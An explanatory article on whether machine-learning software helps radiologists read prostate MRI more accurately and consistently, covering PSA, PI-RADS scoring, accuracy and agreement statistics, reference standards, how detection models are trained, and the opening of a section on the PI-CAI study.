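# Machine learning as an aid to reading prostate MRI: does it make radiologists more accurate and more consistent?

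## Prostate MRI, the PI-RADS score and how software reads a scan

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) of the prostate helps doctors decide whether a man with a suspicious blood test needs a biopsy, and where in the gland to aim the needle. A radiologist scores suspicious areas from 1 to 5 on a standard scale, the Prostate Imaging Reporting and Data System (PI-RADS). Much of that scoring is judgement, and two radiologists often score the same scan differently. Companies and university groups have built machine-learning software that also marks and scores suspicious areas, hoping to make radiologists more accurate and more consistent with one another. One improvement doesn't guarantee the other, because a radiologist can become more accurate without agreeing more with colleagues, and radiologists who agree can all be wrong.

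Prostate cancer is common, and some cases are much more dangerous than others. Kardjadj (2026), in *Precision Diagnostics in Prostate Cancer*, quotes an American Cancer Society estimate of about 333,830 new cases and 36,320 deaths in the United States in 2026. Many prostate cancers would never harm the men who have them, so doctors try to find the dangerous ones and leave the rest alone, as far as they can tell the two kinds apart.

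### From a blood test to a grade

A hypothetical 65-year-old man has a prostate volume of 55 millilitres and a blood level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein the prostate makes, of 7.0 nanograms per millilitre. These figures are the medians of the 360 men whose scans Twilt, Saha and colleagues (2025) used to test radiologists with and without software in *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images*. His PSA is high enough to worry a doctor, but it is weak evidence of cancer because benign enlargement, inflammation and urinary infection also raise PSA. The European Association of Urology (EAU), in its 2026 guidelines, cites a pooled analysis of men referred to a clinic, in which a cut-off of 4.0 detected 93% of cancers but correctly ruled out cancer in only 20% of the men without it. PSA also varies between tests. In a third of men with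 a level below 10, a second measurement differed from the first by more than 1.0. The EAU therefore advises a repeat test after four weeks for a man like him, provided the doctor feels nothing suspicious on examination. If the level stays up, the EAU recommends an MRI before any biopsy.

A man with a score of 1 or 2 will usually go home with a plan for further PSA tests. If his score is higher, he may have a targeted biopsy, in which a urologist takes about three to five thin cores of tissue from the area the radiologist marked, and often a few more from the tissue around it. The older method, systematic biopsy, takes around 12 cores from set positions across the gland, whatever the scan showed.

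A pathologist then examines the cores under a microscope and grades the growth patterns of any cancer from 3 (closest to normal glands) to 5 (most disordered). The grades of two patterns are added to give the Gleason score, which converts to a Gleason grade group from 1 to 5. A score of 6 is group 1; 7 is group 2 if pattern 3 predominates and group 3 if pattern 4 does; 8 is group 4; and 9 or 10 is group 5. Most studies of prostate MRI count group 2 or higher as clinically significant cancer. EAU criticizes researchers for adopting this threshold without a clear rationale, since many group 2 cancers would also go unnoticed for a man's whole life.

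If the scan or the biopsy misses a significant cancer, the man will probably not notice for a long time, because localised prostate cancer seldom causes symptoms and bone pain or urinary trouble tends to come late. He relies on his next PSA test to catch it. This seems to work reasonably well for men at low risk. The EAU cites two studies of men who skipped biopsy after a score of 1 to 3 and a low PSA level for the size of the gland. Doctors had found significant cancer in 1.3% of these men at two years and 3.2% at three.

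A needless biopsy causes pain and sometimes infection. One review of 165 studies found a sepsis rate of 0.9% when the needle goes through the rectum and 0.1% when it goes through the skin behind the scrotum. The longer-lasting harm is a diagnosis of group 1 cancer, which almost never spreads but can lead to years of monitoring or unnecessary treatment. The PRECISION trial randomised men with no earlier biopsy either to systematic biopsy or to an MRI, with targeted biopsy only if the scan was positive. Group 1 cancer was found in 22% of men in the systematic biopsy group and 9% in the MRI group.

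### What the images show, and how PI-RADS combines them

T2-weighted images show anatomy. Healthy tissue in the peripheral zone, the outer part of the gland where most cancers start, looks bright because it holds a lot of fluid, while a cancer there looks dark. The transition zone, the inner part around the urethra, is harder to read because benign nodules fill it as men age.

Diffusion-weighted images depend on how freely water moves. The scanner applies magnetic gradients that weaken the signal from mobile water molecules. Densely packed tumour cells restrict the water's movement, so a tumour keeps more of its signal and looks bright. The strength of the gradients is called the b-value. Because some tissue looks bright for other reasons, the scanner compares images at different b-values and calculates an apparent diffusion coefficient (ADC) for every point, using the relation S(b) = S(0)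 × exp(−b × ADC), where S is the signal. At a b-value of 1,000 seconds per square millimetre, tissue with an ADC of 0.0015 keeps about 22% of its signal, while tissue with an ADC of 0.0008 keeps about 45%. The second tissue looks darker on the resulting ADC map and is more suspicious.

A multiparametric scan adds images taken after an injection of contrast agent, which cancers tend to take up early and strongly. A biparametric scan leaves out this injection. In the PRIME trial, with 490 men at 22 centres, radiologists found significant cancer in 29.2% of men from the biparametric images and 29.6% from the full set. The EAU accepts the shorter scan only where image quality is high and the readers are expert.

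PI-RADS 2.1, the current version, weights these images differently by zone. A lesion in the peripheral zone takes its score from the diffusion images. Contrast matters only when that score is 3, in which case early enhancement raises it to 4. In the transition zone, the score comes from the T2-weighted images because benign nodules can imitate the restricted diffusion of a cancer, as *Transperineal Versus Transrectal Prostate Biopsy in the MRI-Targeted Era* explains. Diffusion can still raise the score there. According to *Detection rates for prostate cancer using PI-RADS 2.1 upgrading rules*, an atypical nodule rises from 2 to 3 if its diffusion is markedly restricted, and a lesion rises from 3 to 4 if its diffusion is markedly restricted and it measures at least 15 mm or extends outside the gland. "Markedly" means more than any other spot in the same zone, so radiologists must judge much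 of this by eye. The man's overall score is that of his highest-scoring lesion. In the American College of Radiology's *PIRADS Report Template* (2019), for example, a man with a 5 in the transition zone and a 4 in the peripheral zone gets an overall 5.

### The score of 3 and PSA density

In a meta-analysis that EAU cites, biopsies found significant cancer in 6% of men with a score of 1, 6% with a 2, 20% with a 3, 55% with a 4 and 83% with a 5. What to do is mostly clear for low and high scores but unclear for a 3, which about one man in five receives. *How to Read Your Prostate MRI Report*, a guide for patients from two American radiology societies, labels it "Intermediate (undetermined)". If every man with a 3 had a biopsy, four out of five would have it needlessly, but the fifth would have a cancer that most doctors would want to know about.

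PSA density helps sort them. It is the PSA level divided by the volume of the prostate, to account for larger glands making more PSA. The 65-year-old man has a density of 7.0 ÷ 55, or 0.13. The EAU gives the following rates of significant cancer, along with advice on biopsy. The rates come from pooled data on 2,199 men who had not had a biopsy before.

| PI-RADS score | Density below 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.15 | 0.15 to 0.20 | Above 0.20 |
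|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 3%: no biopsy | 7%: no biopsy | 8%: no biopsy | 18%: consider |
| 3 | 4%: no biopsy | 13%: consider | 29%: strongly consider | 29%: perform |
| 4–5 | 31%: perform | 54%: perform | 69%: perform | 77%: perform |

At a PSA density of 0.13, the biopsy decision depends on the radiologist's score. A man with a 2 has no biopsy, a man with a 3 discusses having one, and a man with a 4 has one. Some of the percentages come from small groups (the 4% for a score of 3 at low density is 3 cancers in 74 men), and using density to rule out biopsy misses some cancers. Among 1,476 men with a score of 3, skipping biopsy below a density of 0.15 would have spared 817 men the procedure but missed significant cancer in 91, roughly a third of all the significant cancers in the group. *The evolving PI-RADS paradigm* (Ponsiglione, Schoots and Padhani, 2026) describes a planned "PI-RADS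 Pathway 2026" that would add PSA density and other clinical information to the standard.

### Accuracy, worked through on 100 men

Nearly every study of this software reports the same few measures, which can be defined with a small table of 100 men who have had an MRI, 40 of whom have significant cancer. The table divides the men according to the pooled accuracy figures for PI-RADS in the EAU's guidelines, rounded to whole men.

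| PI-RADS score | With significant cancer | Without | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 | 35 | 22 | 57 |
| 3 | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| 1–2 | 2 | 26 | 28 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Someone first has to choose a threshold, the score at or above which a scan counts as positive. At a threshold of 3, 38 of the 40 men with cancer have positive scans, a sensitivity of 95%, and 26 of the 60 men without cancer have negative scans, a specificity of 43%. Raising the threshold to 4 spares 12 men a needless biopsy but misses three more cancers, so specificity rises to 63% and sensitivity falls to 88%. The choice depends on how many needless biopsies are acceptable to avoid missing one cancer. Two studies that use different thresholds can therefore report very different sensitivities for equally skilled radiologists.

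The patient would rather know what his own result means. Positive predictive value is the share of positive scans that turn out to be cancer, which at a threshold of 3 is 38 of 72 here, or 53%. Negative predictive value is the share of negative scans where the man has no cancer, here 26 of 28, or 93%. Both depend heavily on how common cancer is among the men scanned. If only 10 of the 100 men had cancer and the radiologist performed just as well, the positive predictive value would fall to about 16% and the negative predictive value would rise to 99%.

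The AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on choosing a threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen man with cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen man without, counting ties as half. The table contains 40 × 60 = 2,400 pairs of one man with cancer and one without. The man with cancer scores higher in 1,408 pairs and the two men tie in 858, so the AUC is (1,408 + 858/2) / 2,400 = 0.77. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 means that every man with cancer scores higher than every man without.

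Ties lower the figure here because the table groups 4s and 5s together. A finer scale breaks ties, which gives a program with a 100-point output some advantage over a radiologist limited to five steps. To address this, Twilt and colleagues asked their readers (the radiologists and trainees who score scans in a study) for a score from 0 to 100 as well as a PI-RADS category. A high AUC also does not guarantee a sensible threshold for deciding which men to send to biopsy.

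None of these numbers measures agreement. Two radiologists could both produce this exact table and still disagree about which 34 healthy men to alarm.

### What counts as the truth

The counts in the table depend on knowing which 40 men have cancer. In practice, researchers rely on a reference standard, the evidence they accept as the truth, and every reference standard misses something.

Examining the removed prostate misses the fewest cancers, because a pathologist can slice the whole gland every 3 to 4 mm and map any tumours. But surgeons only remove the prostates of men with a cancer diagnosis, so a study restricted to them includes hardly any healthy men and cannot measure specificity well.

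Targeted biopsy can miss a cancer that the MRI does not show or that the needle fails to hit. Systematic biopsy can miss small tumours that lie between its fixed positions. In pooled comparisons of men with no earlier biopsy, the two methods together found significant cancer in 27.7% of men. Only the targeted cores found it in 6.3% of men, and only the systematic cores in 4.3%. On those figures, targeted biopsy alone misses about 16% of the cancers that the combination finds, and systematic biopsy alone misses about 23%. Systematic biopsy found more cancers than targeted biopsy among men aged 45 to 55 in PROBASE, a German screening trial. Of 148 significant cancers, the systematic cores found 139 and the targeted cores found 109, although the MRI showed 135.

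For men who never have a biopsy, researchers can wait and see whether a cancer appears. Twilt and colleagues required at least three years of follow-up before they counted a man as clear, and the PI-RADS committee's *Requirements for AI development and reporting for MRI prostate cancer detection* asks for at least two. A slow-growing cancer can easily go undetected for longer than that. Expert consensus, where a panel of radiologists decides what the scan shows, is even weaker evidence. The panel cannot label a cancer that radiologists cannot see, and a study that scores a program against the panel's labels cannot show that the program is more accurate than the panel. Some studies simply assume that men without a biopsy are clear if their scan looks unsuspicious. *AI-powered prostate cancer detection*, a test of software across several hospitals and scanners, counted these men as negative.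 Nobody checked this assumption, but it is probably right for most of them, because about 90% had a low PSA density.

Pathologists also disagree, even though they examine the tissue itself. Kardjadj reports that they differed so much over the cribriform pattern, an aggressive growth pattern, that their international society had to write a consensus definition. The grade also depends on how the pathologist combines results from different biopsy sites. In an example from EAU, a man has pure pattern 3 cancer at three sites and pure pattern 4 at a fourth. He is in grade group 4 if the worst site counts, and in group 2 or 3 if the pathologist pools all the sites.

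The most awkward problem is that the scan result usually determines who has a biopsy. The table of 100 men can illustrate the resulting verification bias. Suppose none of the 28 men with a score of 1 or 2 has a biopsy, and the researchers count them all as healthy. The two missed cancers are then left out of the calculation, and sensitivity at a threshold of 3 becomes 38 out of 38, or 100%, though the radiologist has not improved. If a program flags one of those two men, the study records a false positive even though he has cancer. A reference standard built on the radiologists' own decisions therefore overstates their accuracy and that of any software that copies them.

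Most large studies end up with a mixture of methods for establishing whether a man has cancer. Of the 360 men in the test set of Twilt and colleagues, 48 had had the prostate removed, 78 had both kinds of biopsy, 47 had targeted biopsy only, 126 had systematic biopsy only and 61 had follow-up alone. The mixture also varied by hospital. At Radboud University Medical Center in Nijmegen, 46% of the men had follow-up alone, while at Ziekenhuisgroep Twente, another Dutch hospital, none did, so "no cancer" meant somewhat different things at the two hospitals.

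### How a detection model works

Detection software starts from the same images as the radiologist, usually the biparametric set. The T2-weighted, diffusion and ADC images have different resolutions, and the patient may have moved between them, so the software first resamples them onto one three-dimensional grid. Each voxel, a small block of that grid, should then hold the T2, diffusion and ADC values for the same bit of tissue. If the alignment is off by a few millimetres, a small tumour can appear dark on one image and be absent from the matching spot on another. The brightness of a T2-weighted image has no fixed units and varies between scanners, so developers also rescale it to a common range.

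Next, many systems run a separate network that outlines the prostate, and often its two zones. This segmentation excludes the bladder and rectum, where bright spots are irrelevant to finding prostate cancer, and provides the prostate volume needed to calculate PSA density.

The detection network learns from scans on which cancers have already been marked. In *AI-powered prostate cancer detection*, one of three expert radiologists outlined each likely significant cancer on the MRI with access to the biopsy report, and another expert checked the outlines in the test set. Each voxel then has a label, 1 inside an outline and 0 outside. The network outputs a number p between 0 and 1 for each voxel, and the training procedure calculates a penalty, commonly −log(p) where the label is 1 and −log(1 − p) where it is 0, so that confident mistakes get the largest penalties. It then adjusts the network's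 weights slightly to reduce the total penalty, and repeats this many thousands of times. Because cancer occupies a tiny fraction of the voxels, a network that output 0 everywhere would be right about almost all of them while missing every cancer, so developers usually penalize errors on cancer voxels more heavily.

Outlining cancers takes hours of expert time. Developers can save that time by training on biopsy results alone, recorded for each region of the gland or for the patient as a whole, and the model learns during training which voxels account for the result. With either method, errors in the reference standard pass into the model, because a cancer that nobody outlined or biopsied is labelled as healthy tissue. Developers also have to set aside some patients for testing. *AI-powered prostate cancer detection* split each hospital's patients by date and developed its model on the earliest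 70%.

On a new scan, the trained network produces a value for every voxel, which the software displays as a heat map over the prostate. The software then groups neighbouring high values into separate lesions and scores each one. The system that Twilt and colleagues used, which came out of the international PI-CAI challenge, averages the maps from five networks. It scores lesions from 0 to 100, and the highest lesion score becomes the patient's score, as in PI-RADS. A single false lesion with a high score is therefore enough to make a healthy man's scan look suspicious.

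Twilt and colleagues converted the raw score, which is not the man's probability of cancer, to a scale of 1 to 10 to make it easier to use. They set the steps so that each held a tenth of 420 other scans. A 10 therefore means that a scan's score ranks with the top tenth of those 420. The steps were uneven among the 360 test patients, each holding 7% to 14% of the men, even though three of the four hospitals had also supplied the 420 scans.

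### Four ways to use the output

In the study by Twilt and colleagues, readers saw the software's output while they read the scan. A separate window showed the heat map laid over the T2-weighted images, with the patient's score beside it, and the readers then gave their own scores. Reading this way takes little extra time, but the radiologist may never form an opinion independent of the software.

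Alternatively, the radiologist scores the scan before seeing the software's output, then keeps or revises her score. This takes longer, but it leaves a record of her initial score, so researchers can count how often the software changed her mind and check whether the changes were improvements.

In triage, the software scores the scans before any radiologist reads them. A mild version moves suspicious scans to the front of the queue, and a radiologist still reads every scan. A stronger version would save labour by clearing the lowest-scoring scans or sending them for a quicker look, but a scan with a low score may then never be read properly even if it shows a cancer.

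When the software is used alone, it replaces the radiologist's reading, and its threshold determines who has a biopsy. Researchers often measure this stand-alone performance because they can do so on stored scans without asking a radiologist to reread them. It is a poor guide to how well a radiologist will perform with the same software, since she may ignore a correct mark or accept a wrong one. The EAU lists triage, decision support and independent second reading as possible uses, and says more research is needed on how people and software work together.

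## How much radiologists disagree, and how agreement is measured

Whether a man has a biopsy can depend on which radiologist reads his scan. Hietikko, Kilpeläinen and colleagues (2020) studied this variation for ProScreen, a Finnish screening trial, in *Expected impact of MRI-related interreader variability on ProScreen prostate cancer screening trial*. They asked all nine radiologists who read prostate MRI at the trial's two centres to score the same 100 scans. Seven had already read more than 500 prostate scans. All nine worked alone from biparametric images, knowing only each man's age, PSA level and the result of a related blood test. The researchers had picked the men to cover the range of grades, so 76 had significant cancer.

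At a threshold of 3, the most sensitive radiologist flagged 97% of the men with significant cancer but cleared only 21% of the men without it. The least sensitive flagged 67% and cleared 75%. On average, the radiologists flagged 82% and cleared 47%. Hietikko and colleagues applied these figures to 1,000 men in a screening programme, 300 of them with significant cancer.

| Radiologist | Men sent to biopsy | With significant cancer | Without | Significant cancers missed |
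|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most sensitive | 846 | 292 | 554 | 8 |
| Average | 639 | 244 | 395 | 56 |
| Least sensitive | 376 | 201 | 175 | 99 |

The projection is rough, because the specificities were estimated from only 24 men and cancers in a screening programme may be harder to see. Even so, it suggests that one radiologist would send more than twice as many men to biopsy as a colleague reading the same images.

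### Percentage agreement and kappa

Hietikko and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.40 for scores of 3 or higher and 0.60 for scores of 4 or 5. To interpret these figures it helps to start with percentage agreement, the share of scans on which two readers give the same answer. Its weakness is that two readers who handed out scores at random would still agree some of the time. Kappa takes this into account:

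κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the share of scans on which the readers agreed. Pe is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each reader called as many scans positive as before but chose them at random. The table shows two hypothetical groups of 100 men, with two readers for each group.

| | Both positive | Both negative | Only reader A positive | Only reader B positive | Agreement | Kappa |
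|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 35 | 35 | 15 | 15 | 70% | 0.40 |
| Group 2 | 5 | 80 | 7 | 8 | 85% | 0.31 |

In group 1, each reader calls half the scans positive. By chance, both would call 0.5 × 0.5 of the scans positive and another 0.5 × 0.5 negative, so Pe is 0.50 and kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.40. In group 2, reader A calls 12 scans positive and reader B calls 13, so Pe is 0.12 × 0.13 + 0.88 × 0.87 = 0.781 and kappa is (0.850 − 0.781) / 0.219, about 0.31.

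The readers in group 2 agree about more men but have the lower kappa, because nearly everyone is negative and readers would often agree on negatives by chance. Kappas from groups with different cancer rates therefore cannot be compared directly. A screening programme, where few men have cancer, can have a lower kappa than a hospital clinic even if its radiologists are just as good. The usual labels (0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial") do not account for the cancer rate.

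The low kappa in group 2 does reflect weak agreement on positive scans, though. If one reader called a man's scan positive, the chance that the other did too is 2 × 5 / (2 × 5 + 15), or 40%, compared with 70% in group 1. Statisticians call this specific agreement. Some researchers also report Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and is less affected when one result is much more common than the other. It is 0.40 in group 1 but 0.81 in group 2, so anyone reading these studies has to check which statistic the researchers used.

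### Several readers and a five-point scale

Fleiss kappa extends the calculation to more than two readers by averaging over every possible pair. In the Finnish study, five of the nine radiologists reported a suspicious lesion in a 64-year-old man whose biopsy was benign, and four did not. Of the 36 possible pairs of radiologists, there were ten in which both reported a lesion and six in which neither did, so agreement on his scan was 16 out of 36, or 44%.

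The nine radiologists scored 75% of the scans 3 or higher and 61% 4 or higher. Those shares and the two kappas imply that the average pair agreed on about 78% of men at a threshold of 3 and 81% at a threshold of 4. Kappa rises from 0.40 at the lower threshold to 0.60 at the higher one, but more than half of that rise comes from the higher threshold splitting the scans more evenly.

Van den Kroonenberg, Barentsz and colleagues had four experts score 352 scans from five Dutch centres (*Real-world Inter-rater Agreement of PI-QUAL Version 2*, 2026). At a threshold of 3, the experts agreed 77% of the time, almost the same rate as the Finnish radiologists, but their kappa was 0.51. (The paper's discussion gives 92% agreement, which does not match its results.) In *Prostate MRI learning curves*, expert reviewers disagreed at the same threshold on 19% of 200 scans. Two experienced radiologists thus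 seem to reach opposite answers for about one man in five, at least among men already suspected of having cancer.

These figures treat each scan as positive or negative. When researchers compare the full scores from 1 to 5, ordinary kappa treats a disagreement between 3 and 4 the same as one between 1 and 5. Weighted kappa penalizes larger disagreements more heavily. With linear weights, the penalty is the number of steps between the two scores. With quadratic weights, it is the square of that number, so a one-step disagreement has a penalty of 1 and a four-step disagreement has a penalty of 16. Weighted kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the total penalty to the penalty expected by chance.

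The intraclass correlation treats the scores as ordinary numbers. It is the variance between patients divided by the total variance, which also includes differences between readers and random inconsistency. If patients contribute a variance of 1.5 and everything else contributes 0.5, the correlation is 1.5 / 2.0 = 0.75. Like kappa, it depends on which patients are in the study, so it falls to 0.50 if the same readers score a more uniform group in which patients contribute only 0.5.

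The intraclass correlation and the quadratically weighted kappa both give little weight to disagreements of one step, but one step can decide whether a man has a biopsy. *An Assessment of PI-RADS v2.1* (Abufaraj, Al-Qalalweh and colleagues, 2026) compared three experienced radiologists who read the scans of 102 men in Jordan. The intraclass correlation was 0.749 and the weighted kappa 0.748, yet at a threshold of 3, one radiologist cleared 20% of the men without significant cancer, another 30% and the third 46%.

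In *Ultra-fast biparametric MRI in prostate cancer assessment*, two readers scored full multiparametric scans of 123 men and agreed with a kappa of 0.83. One reader gave 5 men a score of 3, and the other gave 27 men that score. With these counts, an unweighted kappa could not exceed about 0.75, so the published figure must be weighted. The readers flagged 52 and 50 men at a threshold of 4, but 57 and 77 at a threshold of 3.

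### Agreement on lesions and on patients

Researchers who compare readers patient by patient usually use each man's overall PI-RADS score. This matches the decision about whether to do a biopsy, but two radiologists can both give a man a 4 while pointing to different parts of the prostate. In a lesion-level comparison, they also have to mark the same spot to count as agreeing. Kappa works poorly for lesion-level comparisons because there is no fixed list of places that both readers could have marked but didn't. Without those shared negatives, researchers can't properly calculate how much agreement to expect by chance.

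Greer, Shih and colleagues (2019), in *Interreader Variability of Prostate Imaging Reporting and Data System Version 2*, instead measured specific agreement, which is how often a lesion marked by one radiologist was also marked by another. Nine radiologists from six countries read the scans of 163 men, 110 of whom later had their prostate removed. Specific agreement was 87% for a man's main lesion but only 57% for all marked lesions, so most of the disagreement was over smaller or doubtful spots. When two radiologists marked the same main lesion, they gave it the same score 68% of the time, with a kappa of 0.42.

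Other researchers choose the lesions in advance and ask radiologists only to score them. In *Intra and Inter-Reader Reproducibility of PI-RADSv2* (2019), Smith, Harmon and colleagues showed four radiologists from different hospitals 205 lesions that another radiologist had already found suspicious enough for biopsy. The readers agreed on the exact score 46% of the time, with a kappa of 0.24. Agreement was much lower than in the patient-level studies, but the task was harder because the readers had to choose among several scores rather than two answers, and the selection had removed the healthy-looking scans on which radiologists agree most easily.

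Radiologists can also agree about a lesion but describe its position differently, which matters when a urologist aims the needle from a written report. *All over the map* (Greer, Shih and colleagues, 2018) compared how readers recorded main lesions on the standard PI-RADS diagram of the prostate. Readers named exactly the same sectors for 21% of the lesions that they had detected, although their screenshots showed that they usually meant the same lesion. In *Prostate: simplified MRI anatomy recognition and training*, 43 readers assigned marked regions to the top, middle or bottom of the prostate with a kappa of only 0.40, which rose to 0.57 with a simpler rule for dividing the gland.

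### Why readers disagree

Radiologists disagree partly because each one is inconsistent. Smith and colleagues asked their four radiologists to score the same lesions again after a four-week wash-out period, with the patients in a new order. Each radiologist gave the same score again for 60% to 77% of the lesions (kappa 0.43 to 0.67), so on average they changed their scores for about three lesions in ten. In practice, this inconsistency limits how well radiologists can agree with each other. They disagreed with each other even more than with their own earlier scores, which suggests that they also apply different standards.

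Experience helps, but accuracy doesn't rise steadily with it. Greer and colleagues found that their three most experienced readers cleared 84% of men without cancer at a threshold of 3, while the other six cleared 55%. Sensitivity hardly differed. But the middle group, who had read 500 to 2,000 scans in the previous two years, cleared only 46%, while the least experienced group cleared 64%. With three readers in each group, one or two unusual readers could produce that result. Trainees in *Prostate MRI learning curves* improved fastest over their first 50 scans, which suggests that they learned the basics quickly. The expert reviewers in the same study still disagreed about the exact score for almost a quarter of the men.

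Wallström, Thimansson and colleagues (2024), in *An online national quality assessment survey of prostate MRI reading*, sent ten cases to radiologists across Sweden and compared the answers of 43 of them with the consensus of three experts. The median weighted kappa was 0.53. Some of the readers who agreed least with the experts read as many scans a year as others who agreed almost perfectly. Reading more scans is therefore not enough, possibly because radiologists get too little feedback. Only nine of the 43 had compared more than 50 of their readings with the results of targeted biopsies. A radiologist who never learns her patients' biopsy results has little chance to correct a habit of scoring too high or too low.

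Poor images may leave more room for judgement. Radiologists can grade image quality from 1 to 3 using the current version of PI-QUAL (Prostate Imaging Quality). Van den Kroonenberg and colleagues found that readers gave an equivocal PI-RADS score of 3 to 19% of scans with the lowest quality grade and 13% of scans with higher grades. This is evidence of more uncertain readings, but not direct evidence of more disagreement.

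The four experts also disagreed about image quality. They agreed on whether a scan was adequate only 53% of the time, with a kappa of 0.03, mainly because one of them applied the scale's technical rules strictly and failed 83% of the scans. The other three relied more on how the images looked and failed 12% to 43%. Without the strict reader, agreement rose to 69%. In *Multicenter analysis for inter reader agreement of PIQUAL score v2* (2025), five less experienced readers agreed almost perfectly, with AC1 values from 0.82 to 0.90. Van den Kroonenberg and colleagues attribute this to a meeting at which those readers had settled how to use the scale, which would mean that the meeting improved agreement more than expertise did.

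Studies conflict on whether radiologists agree more about lesions in the peripheral zone or the transition zone. Greer and colleagues found less agreement in the transition zone. When one reader gave a lesion there a 4 on the T2-weighted images, another did so only 25% of the time. Abufaraj and colleagues found more agreement in the transition zone, with an intraclass correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.66 in the peripheral zone. Greer and colleagues' readers used version 2 of PI-RADS, while Abufaraj and colleagues' readers used version 2.1, which had revised the rules for the transition zone. The revision may have improved agreement there, but the two studies also used different statistics and had few readers.

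There is less doubt that readers often disagree about a score of 3. In the study by Greer and colleagues, specific agreement was 21% for a 3 and 67% for a 4. Smith and colleagues found that, among lesions given a 3 by at least one of four readers, three or more readers chose that score for only 9% in the first round and 8% in the second. Readers can disagree with a middle score by going either higher or lower, and the wording of the criteria does little to prevent this. Readers have to decide whether a dark area is "moderately" or "markedly" dark, and Greer and colleagues suggest that an atlas of example images would make the boundary clearer.

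Measurements vary too. Smith and colleagues estimated that two measurements of the same lesion could differ by up to 4.8 mm through ordinary variation, enough to move some lesions across the 15 mm threshold in PI-RADS. In the Swedish survey, estimates of one man's prostate volume ranged from 40 to 107 ml. His PSA was 5.6, so his PSA density could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.14. Under the EAU's table, a man with a score of 3 would discuss a biopsy at the higher density but not have one at the lower.

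### Each reader's own threshold

Two radiologists can see the same things in a scan and still differ over how suspicious it must look to score a 3 or a 4. Smith and colleagues suggest that some readers follow the wording of PI-RADS strictly while others consider what the score will mean for the patient. The most and least sensitive radiologists in the Finnish study fit this pattern, since the one who found more cancers also flagged more healthy men as suspicious.

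A one-point difference in score can change which patients get a biopsy. In *Diagnostic performance benchmarks of MRI for prostate cancer*, which covers 33,759 patients, raising the threshold for a positive scan from 3 to 4 lowered pooled sensitivity from 93% to 82% and raised specificity from 52% to 78%. If the local rule is to do a biopsy at 4, a radiologist who habitually gives a 3 where her colleague gives a 4 has much the same effect on her patients as raising the threshold.

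Radiologists in different regions can score scans differently. Wallström, Alterbeck and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Magnetic Resonance Imaging Assessment and Biopsy Outcomes*, studied 416 men from two Swedish screening programmes. Among 50-year-olds, local radiologists gave a score of 4 to 18% of men in Skåne and 5% in Västra Götaland. When two specialists reread all the scans without knowing the original results, the figures were 7.6% and 7.8%, which showed that the difference had come from the readers. One large centre in Skåne accounted for much of the difference, and 17 of the 26 men given a 4 there had benign biopsies.

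The specialists' scores also matched the biopsy results better. Of the men they scored 4 or 5 who had a biopsy, 82% had significant cancer, compared with 57% for the local readers. But no one had an extra biopsy because of the rereading, and most men whose scans looked clear never had one. The study therefore cannot show how many cancers either group of readers missed.

Westphalen, McCulloch and colleagues (2020), in *Variability of the Positive Predictive Value of PI-RADS for Prostate MRI*, found that the share of lesions with a given score that contained significant cancer varied widely between centres. They collected biopsy results for 3,449 men from 26 centres, most of them in the United States. The estimated share for lesions with a score of 4 was 39% overall, but it was below 25% at a quarter of the centres and above 55% at another quarter. For all lesions with a score of 3 or higher,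 the estimate was 35%, and the middle half of the centres ranged from 27% to 48%.

Radiologists are responsible for only some of this spread. Each centre read its own patients' scans, so Westphalen and colleagues could not compare two readings of the same scan. Predictive value also depends on the cancer rate among the patients, the accuracy of needle placement and the pathologist's grading. Some centres contributed few patients (the smallest sent 13), which adds random variation. The spread persisted when the researchers grouped men by whether they had had a previous biopsy, but they could not measure the true cancer rate at each centre. Whatever the cause, a patient with a score of 4 had roughly a one in four chance of significant cancer at some hospitals and a better than even chance at others.

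### Why agreement is not accuracy

In Sweden, the specialists were more consistent than the local readers and apparently more accurate. But readers can agree with each other and still be wrong. Eight of the nine Finnish radiologists missed a large grade group 3 cancer that had grown beyond the prostate, and eight of the nine reported cancer in a man whose biopsy showed only inflammation. On each of these scans, 28 of the 36 pairs of readers agreed on the wrong answer. That is 78%, the same as the average agreement for the whole study.

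In an extreme example of this, two radiologists separately read scans of 100 men, 40 of whom have significant cancer. Each misses 4 cancers and flags 12 healthy men, but they never make a mistake about the same man. Each has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. They disagree about 32 men, so their agreement is 68% and their kappa is only 0.36.

If both radiologists instead copy a program that misses 8 cancers and flags 18 healthy men, their agreement rises to 100% and their kappa to 1, but sensitivity falls to 80% and specificity to 70%. They also lose the benefit of a second opinion. When they worked separately, at least one of them caught each cancer. Now both miss the same 8, as would any other radiologist who copied the program. Real radiologists' mistakes overlap more than in this example because some cancers are hard for everyone to see, but a second reader can still catch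 the first reader's mistake only if they don't make it too.

Accurate readers must agree to some extent. Two readers who are each right about 84 of 100 men must agree about at least 68 of them, as these two did. But readers can also agree because they make the same mistakes. If kappa rises when radiologists all see the same software output, they may be making fewer mistakes or making the same ones, and we can tell which only by comparing their readings with biopsy or follow-up results. Judging software by how often it agrees with radiologists has the same problem, because a program that has learned their mistakes will agree with them very well.

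## Studies that compare software alone with radiologists

The most direct way to test a detection program is to run it on stored scans that radiologists have also read, and check both sets of answers against biopsy and follow-up results. The largest early test of this kind was PI-CAI (Prostate Imaging: Cancer AI). Saha, Bosma and colleagues (2024) reported it in *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in prostate cancer detection on MRI (PI-CAI)*. They collected 10,207 scans of 9,129 men, taken from 2012 to 2021 at three Dutch centres and one Norwegian centre. Pathologists had confirmed significant cancer in 2,440 of the cases. Health~Holland, a Dutch public-private partnership, and the European Union paid for the work.

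### The competition behind the software

*PI-CAI Study Evaluates AI for Detecting Prostate Cancer on MRI* (UroToday, 2025) is an interview with the lead author, Anindo Saha, who said that earlier research had been fragmented, with groups using different reference standards and the largest datasets holding only about 2,000 scans. He and his colleagues therefore ran a public competition, releasing scans and the code for some baseline programs and inviting anyone to do better. Entrants uploaded their programs to a website that ran them on hidden scans, so nobody could adjust a program to suit the test. By February 2024, more than 1,500 people had joined and the organisers had received over 350 programs.

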